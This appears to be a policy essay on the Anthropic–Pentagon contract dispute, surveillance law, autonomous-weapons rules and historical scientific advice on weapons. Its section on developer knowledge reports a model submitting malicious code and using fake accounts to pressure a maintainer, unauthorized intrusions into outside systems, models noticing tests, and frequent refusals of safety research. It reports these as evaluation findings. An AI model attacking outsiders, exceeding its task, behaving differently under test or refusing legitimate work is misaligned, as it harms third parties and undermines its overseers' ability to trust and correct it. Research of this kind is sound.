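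The case for deferring to legislatures depends largely on why no law restricts a use. If legislators considered the use and chose to leave the decision to the Pentagon, a company that forbids it is substituting its judgment for theirs. If there is no law because nobody foresaw the use, the company is not overriding any democratic decision.

By this standard, Anthropic has only a weak democratic argument for banning fully autonomous weapons. Congress has repeatedly asked for information about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, without forbidding the weapons it permits, so legislators know that such weapons are possible. A developer that defers to Congress would do better to rely on evidence that its model makes too many mistakes. The case for temporarily banning AI analysis of purchased data about Americans is stronger because, as Amodei has argued, lawmakers did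 not anticipate it when they wrote surveillance law.

A developer could go beyond promising to reconsider that ban and write into the contract that it lapses once Congress passes a law on the subject, whether or not the company likes the law. The Pentagon would then know when the restriction would end, and an administration that dislikes it would have a reason to ask Congress for a clear rule. The company would also have to lobby honestly, since it could otherwise keep the ban in force by helping to block the law.

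## Whether existing law is an adequate limit

How much a developer's own restrictions add depends on what the law already forbids. An "any lawful use" clause allows mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without a human decision unless the law forbids them, in which case Anthropic's bans on both added little. Officials might also secretly decide that the law allows a use it forbids.

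### What the law says about surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a judge's warrant to read an American's email. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a special court, and agents generally need an order from that court to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence.

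People have much less protection for records they share with companies. In two cases in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect some of these records, such as bank records. It limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the police needed a warrant for seven days of records showing which cell towers a man's phone had used. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts what agencies may demand from phone and internet companies, but it does not cover data brokers, which compile and sell personal information.

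In a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) explain how agencies use this gap. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it, and follow one of them to other places. Several Pentagon agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), have bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites a person visits.

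### From a weather app to a profile

Suppose a nurse in Ohio has a weather app on her phone. X-Mode, a data broker, paid app developers to include code that sent it users' locations, and it sold the data to military customers. Its sources included a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The table shows how the nurse's data gets from the broker to a finished profile.

| What the agency does | Does it need a warrant? |
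|---|---|
| Buys a file of phone movements that includes hers, without her name | No |
| Searches the file for phones in Ohio | No. The Defense Intelligence Agency requires only its own officials' approval |
| Has a model match her phone's usual stops to a house and a hospital, and find her name | No, on the agencies' reading of *Carpenter* |
| Has the model add her public posts and purchased records of her web browsing | No, on the same reading |
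| Demands a week of cell tower records from her phone company | Yes, at least in a criminal investigation |
| Reads her email | Yes, or an order from the FISA court |

By the fourth step, the agency may know where she works and worships, whom she visits and what she reads, and no judge has been involved. A human analyst could build the same profile of one nurse, but a model could build one for every phone in the file, and it would sometimes attach the wrong name. According to the ACLU and CDT brief, police are known to have wrongfully arrested at least 12 Americans after relying on mistaken face recognition matches.

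*Carpenter* gives the nurse's lawyers a plausible argument about the third step. The Court was troubled that phone records covered everyone, reached into the past, and revealed things the police could not otherwise have known. The same is true of the broker's file. The Defense Intelligence Agency replies that *Carpenter* was a narrow decision and did not address purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, has suggested other reasons the case might not apply, including that the seller consents to the sale.

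The consent argument seems weak. If a company's consent were enough, the protection in *Carpenter* would depend on whether the phone company was willing to sell. A better argument is that government agencies should be able to buy what any advertiser can. But an advertiser rarely combines the nurse's movements with government records, and it cannot arrest her.

The Pentagon's own rules add few limits to those in existing law. Its 2016 manual on intelligence activities lets agencies intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans, including information for sale, if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of their functions. Internal rules can still restrain people. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in its memo that officials had approved only five searches of its American location data in two and a half years, but no statute prevented them from approving many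 more.

### The Pentagon's assurance

OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and plans none, though officials may not count the analysis of purchased records as surveillance. The ACLU and CDT reply that agencies already "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk.

Neuberger, who has worked at the NSA, thinks Anthropic overreached, while the ACLU supports the company. Yet in her CNAS essay she agrees with the ACLU that agencies may legally use purchased data, so it is reasonable to conclude that an "any lawful use" clause would permit at least some of what Anthropic feared.

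The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but a ban on unlawful surveillance does not limit lawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

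The ACLU and CDT show that the Pentagon buys Americans' data and that the law does little to stop it from analyzing the data with AI, but they do not show that it has built profiles of Americans on a large scale. Their examples of AI use come mostly from other parts of the government, such as Customs and Border Protection, which flags drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. The Pentagon also has a reason to resist a strict ban on analyzing Americans' data. Commercial files mix Americans with foreigners, so the ban could keep analysts from searching a file for a foreign spy.

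Anthropic's own limit also had a gap. The brief cites a New York Times report that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA. Section 702 of that act does not require individual warrants. According to the brief, the government uses it against nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who talk to the targets. Analysts may then search these communications for Americans' messages without a warrant.

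### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The main rule on them is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). The original 2012 version, quoted in FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*, defines them as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has activated them. That definition is close to what Anthropic refused to support.

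The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Operators also need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

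The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a ten-kilometer square for two hours and destroy any missile launcher it finds. She has used her judgment in choosing the area, the time and the type of target, even though nobody reviews the strikes. If the drone had passed its tests and reviews, the directive would allow this use, which Anthropic's ban would forbid. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

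The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision, like the original, did not define "appropriate", which leaves room for disagreement. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war, reads the standard as flexible but argues that commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. Neuberger adds that military culture strongly favors keeping a human in the loop, although doctrine does not require it. That culture may restrain officers more than the directive does, but a new defense secretary can change it, and companies have no way to enforce it.

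The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews it normally requires, including weapons that defend a base against a sudden or overwhelming attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects and not people. Michael's example of a laser shooting down a swarm of drones over a base appears to qualify. This supports his complaint that Anthropic's original ban was too broad, because the Pentagon already considered such defenses less risky. His missile shield less clearly qualifies, because the exemption is for local defense.

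The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to an analyst may fall outside it, even if the analyst approves nearly every recommendation within seconds. Human rights groups raised the same objection to Anthropic's ban. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole process of finding and attacking a target as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* would keep the existing framework but tighten its definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

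### Changing the directive

The deputy defense secretary signed both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise it again without asking Congress. The deputy can also waive the senior reviews it requires when there is an urgent military need. Bills in Congress would write parts of the directive into law, but until one passes, a company that accepts "any lawful use" accepts whatever the current version permits.

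Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that Hegseth's January memorandum on AI strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. This is probably too strong. Trump's June memorandum told Hegseth to update the directive, which would hardly have been necessary if the January memorandum had already set aside the directive's central rule. Liang reads the January memorandum more cautiously, as implying that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

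Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue the update, and told him to review the directive every year afterward. The 2023 text is therefore a good guide to the rules during Anthropic's negotiations but not to what the Pentagon will permit in 2028. The instructions could support a stricter or a looser text, because they call for reliable and controllable systems but also for eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. They define "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it.

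Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether 90 days left enough time for analysis. He also warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases or airspace, and that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident.

### What the law of armed conflict adds

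The directive requires anyone who authorizes or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons for legality. The law of war applies regardless of the directive. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and respect proportionality, but it has no general rule that a human must approve each attack.

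These principles could still make an unreliable weapon illegal to use. Suppose a drone fires on every vehicle its software labels hostile, and only a third of those labels are correct. A commander who knew this would struggle to justify using the drone near a market. If Amodei is right that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, the law already forbids some of the uses he refused to support.

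The law sets no maximum error rate, and commanders must judge from the information they have. A commander who has seen only good test results might lawfully launch a weapon that turns out to make terrible mistakes. Anthropic's ban therefore matters most where the company and the Pentagon disagree about how well Claude works. A court is unlikely to settle that disagreement before anyone uses the weapon.

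### Deciding in secret what is lawful

Most legal questions about classified programs never reach a judge. Executive branch lawyers answer them, and outsiders may not learn the question or the answer. The ACLU and CDT argue that a promise to follow the law is therefore worth little for such programs. The government's warrantless wiretapping after 2001 is the best test of their claim.

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the FISA court. The program, later known as StellarWind, also collected records of communications in bulk. FISA stated that its procedures were the exclusive means for this kind of wiretapping. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, wrote opinions concluding that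 the president's wartime powers prevailed over FISA. Until 2003 he was the only lawyer in that office who knew about the program, so none of his colleagues could check his reasoning.

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office that year, concluded that parts of the program had no adequate legal basis. Bush renewed it in March 2004 over the Justice Department's objections, and agreed to changes only after senior officials prepared to resign. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. The legal opinions became public years after that, and the ACLU and CDT brief says independent lawyers then widely rejected them.

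If the NSA had bought software in 2001 under an "any lawful use" clause, the government could have said that StellarWind complied from its first day. A contractual ban on such surveillance might not have helped much either, since Yoo had found a way around an act of Congress. The phone companies that cooperated at least knew what the NSA wanted from them, but a developer whose model runs on a classified network may never find out how the government uses it.

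Defenders of the existing system can point out that government lawyers eventually forced changes. Goldsmith's objections mattered because he had access to the program, a clear statute to cite and the authority to withdraw his office's approval. But the changes took more than two years and depended on who happened to hold the job.

### What courts and inspectors can correct

Courts have corrected secret interpretations of the law after the public learned of them. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that let it demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The government had decided that every call was relevant because a few might prove useful later. The FISA court approved this interpretation in secret after hearing only from the government. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the program in 2013. One of the law's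 main drafters then told a court that collection on this scale was nothing like the subpoenas Congress had used as a model for the law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize the program, and within weeks Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

Without a leak, people rarely know they have grounds to sue. The government often does not tell defendants that secret surveillance contributed to the evidence against them. It sometimes gathers the same evidence again by ordinary means, a practice called "parallel construction". In civil cases, it argues that plaintiffs cannot prove anyone spied on them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 on that ground in 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Plaintiffs who do have public evidence may still lose because the government says a trial would expose state secrets.

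The nurse in Ohio would face all of these obstacles. She would probably never learn that an agency had bought her data, and if she did, she would have to show that the agency had picked her out of millions of people in the file. Her best chance of a ruling might come from a criminal case in which prosecutors openly relied on purchased data.

Inspectors can examine classified programs without waiting for a lawsuit, but they generally cannot stop them. In 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies issued a public report on StellarWind, as Congress had required. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive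 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to follow those guidelines, so the finding suggests that the Pentagon does not always meet its written standards.

The department has also been slow to hire people to oversee this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic.

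### Legal gaps and distrust

The dispute over purchased data is mostly a legal one. The two sides know roughly what agencies may buy, and Congress could settle the matter with a statute specifying when agencies need a warrant to buy or analyze Americans' data. Such a statute would remove much of Anthropic's reason for a separate ban, though officials might still secretly reinterpret it as they did FISA.

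The law on autonomous weapons is fairly clear, but Anthropic dislikes what it permits. A stricter law could require a human decision on each attack, whereas the current rules rely on officials to test weapons honestly and reject those that fail. Anthropic doubted that Claude was ready for this use and wanted the contract to ban it, while the Pentagon wanted to judge Claude's readiness itself. Better evidence about Claude would narrow this disagreement more than another legal opinion.

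The government distrusts developers in turn. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions for up to a year. Read literally, the memorandum conflicts with OpenAI's claim that it fully controls the safety software around its classified models, because software that can block a forbidden request could also block a lawful one.

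## Who knows what the models can reliably do

Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons in advance, and it justified this partly by claiming to know Claude better than the Pentagon did. In a January 15, 2026 email quoted in the Northern District of California ruling, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer that only warns officials also claims to know its model better than they do, but it leaves the decision to them. Nobody knows everything about a model, so whether the claim is true depends on which facts matter.

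### Three kinds of knowledge

If an Army headquarters wanted Claude to read incoming field reports and suggest targets, officers would need to know at least three things before trusting it.

| | Example of a question | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| General behavior | Does Claude invent details, or agree too readily with the person asking? | Anthropic, which trains Claude and tests it on many kinds of work |
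| Performance on the task | How often does it suggest the wrong building, given reports like the ones this headquarters receives? | The military, which has the reports and can find out the right answers |
| Use | Do officers check each suggestion, and how long do they spend on it? | The headquarters and its commanders |

Anthropic's advantage is clearest in knowing how its models behave in general. The company chose the training data and methods, and it sees problems that arise across many commercial customers. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that language models can give answers that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. But since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, so lessons from the commercial version, such as those from the refusals at the Centers for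 Disease Control and Prevention, may not apply to Claude Gov.

The Pentagon knows, or could know, more about how the models perform on military tasks. On this point, Lin relied on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut and cited in its own defense. According to Ramasamy, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon therefore has the results closest to military use. Lin's account includes no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how well Claude did or whether the tests covered anything like choosing targets.

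Anthropic knows least about how customers use its models. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it depends on what customers tell it. Ramasamy said that, apart from the negotiations over Anthropic's restrictions, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that Claude is reliable, because satisfied customers may not have noticed its mistakes. For example, an officer who reads a fluent summary of field reports will rarely notice that it left one out.

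Amodei therefore had good reason to say that Claude has failure modes that matter in war. A model that sometimes invents details in office work will probably do so in combat too. But this general knowledge isn't enough to work out the failure rate for a particular weapon in a particular place. Lin's summary of the emails includes no such figure and no sign that the Pentagon responded with its own results. The two sides argued about who should judge Claude's reliability, but the public record doesn't show them comparing measurements of it.

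### What a developer can miss in its own model

Developers don't fully know even how their models behave in general. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure what the model could do, the institute connected it to the internet and ran it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

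UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to its *Incident Report*, its security staff discovered the problem on July 28, when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems.

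In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed it too.

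The Pentagon cannot learn from these runs how often Claude would misbehave on a classified network, which is not connected to the open internet. The runs are most relevant to offensive cyber operations, which closely resemble the exercise and which Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed. An officer who orders a model to break into one network needs it to leave others alone. The replays suggest that stating this limit in the instructions may not be enough, and that asking the model whether an action is harmful is a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action.

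They also show how a test can mislead. If a model behaves badly because it believes the situation isn't real, a military exercise might reveal faults that would not appear in an operation. The opposite error is worse, because a model that recognizes a test might behave well only until the test ends. Newer Claude models attacked less often in UK AISI's replays but more often remarked that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was simulated.

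Anthropic had found some similar conduct on its own. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, it announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems in three earlier tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August in a further set of transcripts, which they came across while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

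For about seven months Anthropic held evidence of a serious failure without knowing it, and found it only because an outsider had asked for records. The episode weakens the case of any developer that cites its own testing as conclusive. It also supports giving developers access to transcripts, since nobody could run a search of that size without them. Anthropic has no transcripts to search on a classified network, so only the government could do such a review there.

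Outside testers can also find the fault the Pentagon fears most, a model that refuses legitimate work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. The method transfers well to military planning. Before any commander depended on a model, testers could give it several hundred realistic planning tasks and count the refusals.

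### War games and target identification

Tests that put language models in military settings are harder to apply to real decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 simulated crises, and no model chose to give in completely. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

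Payne's models played heads of state, with no generals or diplomats to argue with and no real cities at risk. The Pentagon is much more likely to use a model as an adviser or analyst, and developers have since replaced all three models. The 95 percent figure therefore poorly predicts what a military assistant would recommend today. The effect of the deadline is more useful, because real crises have deadlines and a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have reported that GPT-5.2 was cautious.

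Changes in conditions matter at least as much in target identification. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven's software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30 percent or below. Maven was using image recognition at the time, and newer systems are probably better, so these results are weak evidence of how Claude or Gemini would do. But a developer without military footage would have trouble predicting a failure like the drop in snow.

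Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, explain why such drops are common. They are neuroscientists, policy researchers and a specialist from the US Army War College, and they present an argument without new test data. AI systems are "brittle", meaning their performance can fall quickly in situations unlike their training data, even when a person would see little difference. The paper gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. As engineers adjust it to pass those tests, its performance in the tropics may get worse, and nobody will notice until it is used in combat there.

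The same problem could affect the test data that the Pentagon may share with developers under the July 2025 contracts. If a company trains its next model on the shared examples, a high score on them will no longer show how that model handles new ones. The Pentagon could avoid this by withholding some data, preferably from places and seasons the shared data doesn't cover.

### Can the government test for itself?

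The Pentagon's most independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983 to check whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. It reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to about 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that some of its functions were redundant. The proposed funding cut would shrink it further.

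To be 95 percent confident that a model makes a certain serious mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need to run about 3,000 realistic cases and see no such mistake. Someone has to collect those cases and establish the right answer to each. Testers must then rerun them all on each new model, quickly enough to meet Hegseth's 30-day target. Software can do much of the rerunning, so the main constraint is the expert labor needed to build a good set of cases. A smaller office can manage this work for a few uses at most.

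Other parts of the Pentagon test models too, including the teams that approve each version of Claude, but they belong to an organization under orders to deploy AI quickly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that militaries around the world have complained that they lack the AI expertise to keep their rules up to date, and that current certification procedures offer little guidance on measuring AI systems.

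Civilian institutes have more of that expertise. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Trump administration renamed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their models before release. It concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. UK AISI does similar work and has published more detailed accounts of how models go wrong. Neither institute was set up to measure how well a model picks targets, and a British body could hardly examine classified American operations. Their results mostly concern general behavior, which the developer already knows the most about, so the Pentagon would mainly use them to check what the developer reports.

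That check depends on careful testing, and outsiders don't always test carefully either. UK AISI routinely gave its agents access to the open internet, but has since stopped. In Anthropic's four incidents, an outside partner built the exercises and told Claude it had no internet connection, but a setup mistake had given it one. The White House has also been dealing with the companies directly. In August 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and developers were preparing secret safety measures together, and that lawmakers had called the approach ad hoc. Secrecy may protect sensitive methods, but it leaves Congress with no results to compare with a developer's promises.

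### The "black box" argument

Two judges doubted Anthropic's case at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May 2026, partly because nobody could be sure what Claude would do. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government. No one can tell how a trained model will respond to a given order by reading its billions of numbers, as an engineer might read ordinary software.

James Harlow, a government lawyer, developed the argument before Lin in July. Parloff (2026) paraphrased the hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it was built to specification, but can't do that with a frontier model. He added that Anthropic has privileged access to the model during training and could add a guardrail without telling the customer. Because the military regularly needs new versions, Anthropic would have repeated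 chances to do so. Lin asked how this differed from drones, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct command in any shipment. Harlow answered that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware.

His argument combines two problems. The model may do something nobody intended, as Mythos 5 did in Britain, and the developer may intend something it hasn't disclosed. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that opacity and privileged access are features of every frontier AI company, a point the government largely conceded in the same case. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models in private and replace them often, so switching from Claude to Gemini would give the Pentagon another opaque model. Mongan added that a saboteur would have promised the Pentagon whatever it wanted instead of arguing openly over two restrictions.

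Grogan's proposal that the government hold the weights would do little about the second problem, because inspecting the weights would not reveal a guardrail the developer had trained into them. Testing can catch a guardrail that affects ordinary requests but might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. Using several vendors helps more, since a hidden restriction in one model is unlikely to appear in all of them. However, models trained by similar methods on similar data may share unintended faults.

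The D.C. Circuit's September ruling relied mainly on restrictions and refusals that the Pentagon already knew about. The majority also excused Hegseth from working out which uses of Claude were risky. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use". That may be a fair way to choose a supplier in a hurry, but the decision to exclude Claude therefore produced no new knowledge of what Claude can reliably do.

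The black-box argument also supports Anthropic's position on weapons more than the government's lawyers acknowledged. If a model is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust it in a contractor's software, it is hard to see how it could be predictable enough to choose and attack targets without a person reviewing each attack. The Pentagon could answer that it would first run further tests, which its own directive requires. But no developer can predict a model's behavior from its parameters, so nobody should believe a rival's promise that its model is ready until that model has gone through the same tests.

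## What happened when scientists advised on defense

Better tests of AI models will help only if officials act on the results. Developers have advised the Pentagon for just a few years, mostly in secret, so there is little direct evidence of whether officials act on their advice. Much more evidence exists about the physicists and chemists who have advised governments on weapons since the Second World War, because historians can now read many of their reports and compare them with what presidents and ministers did next.

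### Britain's bombing estimate, 1942

In early 1942 two of Britain's leading scientific advisers disagreed about how much damage bombers could do to Germany. Frederick Lindemann, recently made Lord Cherwell, was a physicist and close friend of Winston Churchill, and could send the prime minister a note on any subject. Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defenses, advised the Ministry of Aircraft Production and had no such access.

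On March 30 Lindemann told Churchill that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. *Estimation of bombing effect* (1942) records his calculation. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime, and each ton to make 100 to 200 people homeless. He also expected British factories to build about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. If half of their bombs hit Germany's 58 largest towns, where some 22 million people lived, at least 20 million people would lose their homes.

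Lindemann's arithmetic was correct, but the numbers he used were uncertain. If the factories had built only 7,000 bombers, and only a quarter of the bombs had hit the towns, his lowest figure would have fallen from 20 million to 7 million. A quarter was plausible, because a 1941 study of aerial photographs had found that only about one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

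In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell* (April 20, 1942), Tizard told Lindemann, who was Lord Cherwell, that the bombing could not be decisive before mid-1943. He wrote to the air minister, Archibald Sinclair, the same day that he did not disagree with the policy but that it could succeed only on a much larger scale. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who ran the Admiralty's research on naval operations, also thought Lindemann's figure far too high, and he wanted more long-range aircraft to hunt submarines. Tizard's letters show a narrower disagreement, about numbers and timing, than the clash over the whole bombing policy that the novelist C. P. Snow later made famous.

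The Royal Air Force was already attacking German towns under a February directive when Lindemann wrote his note. Two days earlier, it had burned the port of Lübeck with 234 aircraft. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley*, found that the Air Ministry's own estimate differed little from Lindemann's and agreed that 250,000 tons of bombs would do decisive damage. According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, Churchill thought on March 13 that bombing would not be decisive but was "better than doing nothing".

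Lindemann therefore gave a scientific argument for something the government was already doing, and the government might have continued even if everyone had accepted Tizard's corrections. Lindemann's estimate was badly wrong. Allied bombers eventually dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, and an American survey after the war put the number of people made homeless at about 7.5 million.

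Lindemann kept Churchill's trust and returned to government with him in 1951. Tizard left for an Oxford college within a year of the dispute, but came back after the war to chair the government's committee on defense research. Blackett, who later criticized Britain's plans for an atomic bomb, had little influence on defense policy until the 1960s.

### The atomic bomb, 1945

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised US Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton reported this to scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had worked on the bomb. Seven of them then formed a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, to study the question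 themselves.

In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues said that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, but they thought they had a duty to speak because they were among the few people who knew of the danger of nuclear weapons. They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later, in August 1949.

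The Franck Report argued mainly that if the United States destroyed a city without warning, other countries would not trust its offer to give up such weapons. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an international agreement looked unlikely, the report said, it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, because that would delay the arms race.

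Franck took the report to Washington himself, and historians disagree about who read it. Manhattan Project officials were angry enough to censor even the original. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), and the surviving copy show that they inked out a full sentence and changed a description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket to a thousand times.

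The Interim Committee also heard directly from its own Scientific Panel, made up of Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. On June 16, the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration. The panel's members could think of none "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying they had no "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

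By then the panel had already given an opinion on those problems. Physicists can judge whether a bomb exploding over a desert would be visible from 20 miles away, but predicting whether it would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender requires knowledge of Japanese politics, and deciding whether the alternatives to destroying a city are "acceptable" is a moral judgment. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation.

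The Interim Committee accepted the panel's view on June 21, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. But the panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could help control it. The committee reduced this to having President Harry Truman mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. Truman told Stalin only that it had a weapon of unusual destructive force.

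The Chicago scientists lost the argument but mostly kept their careers. Glenn Seaborg, who signed the report, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear program. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where scientists could make such arguments publicly.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, was made up of scientists and engineers whose official job was to advise the commission on technical matters. It met for two days at the end of October.

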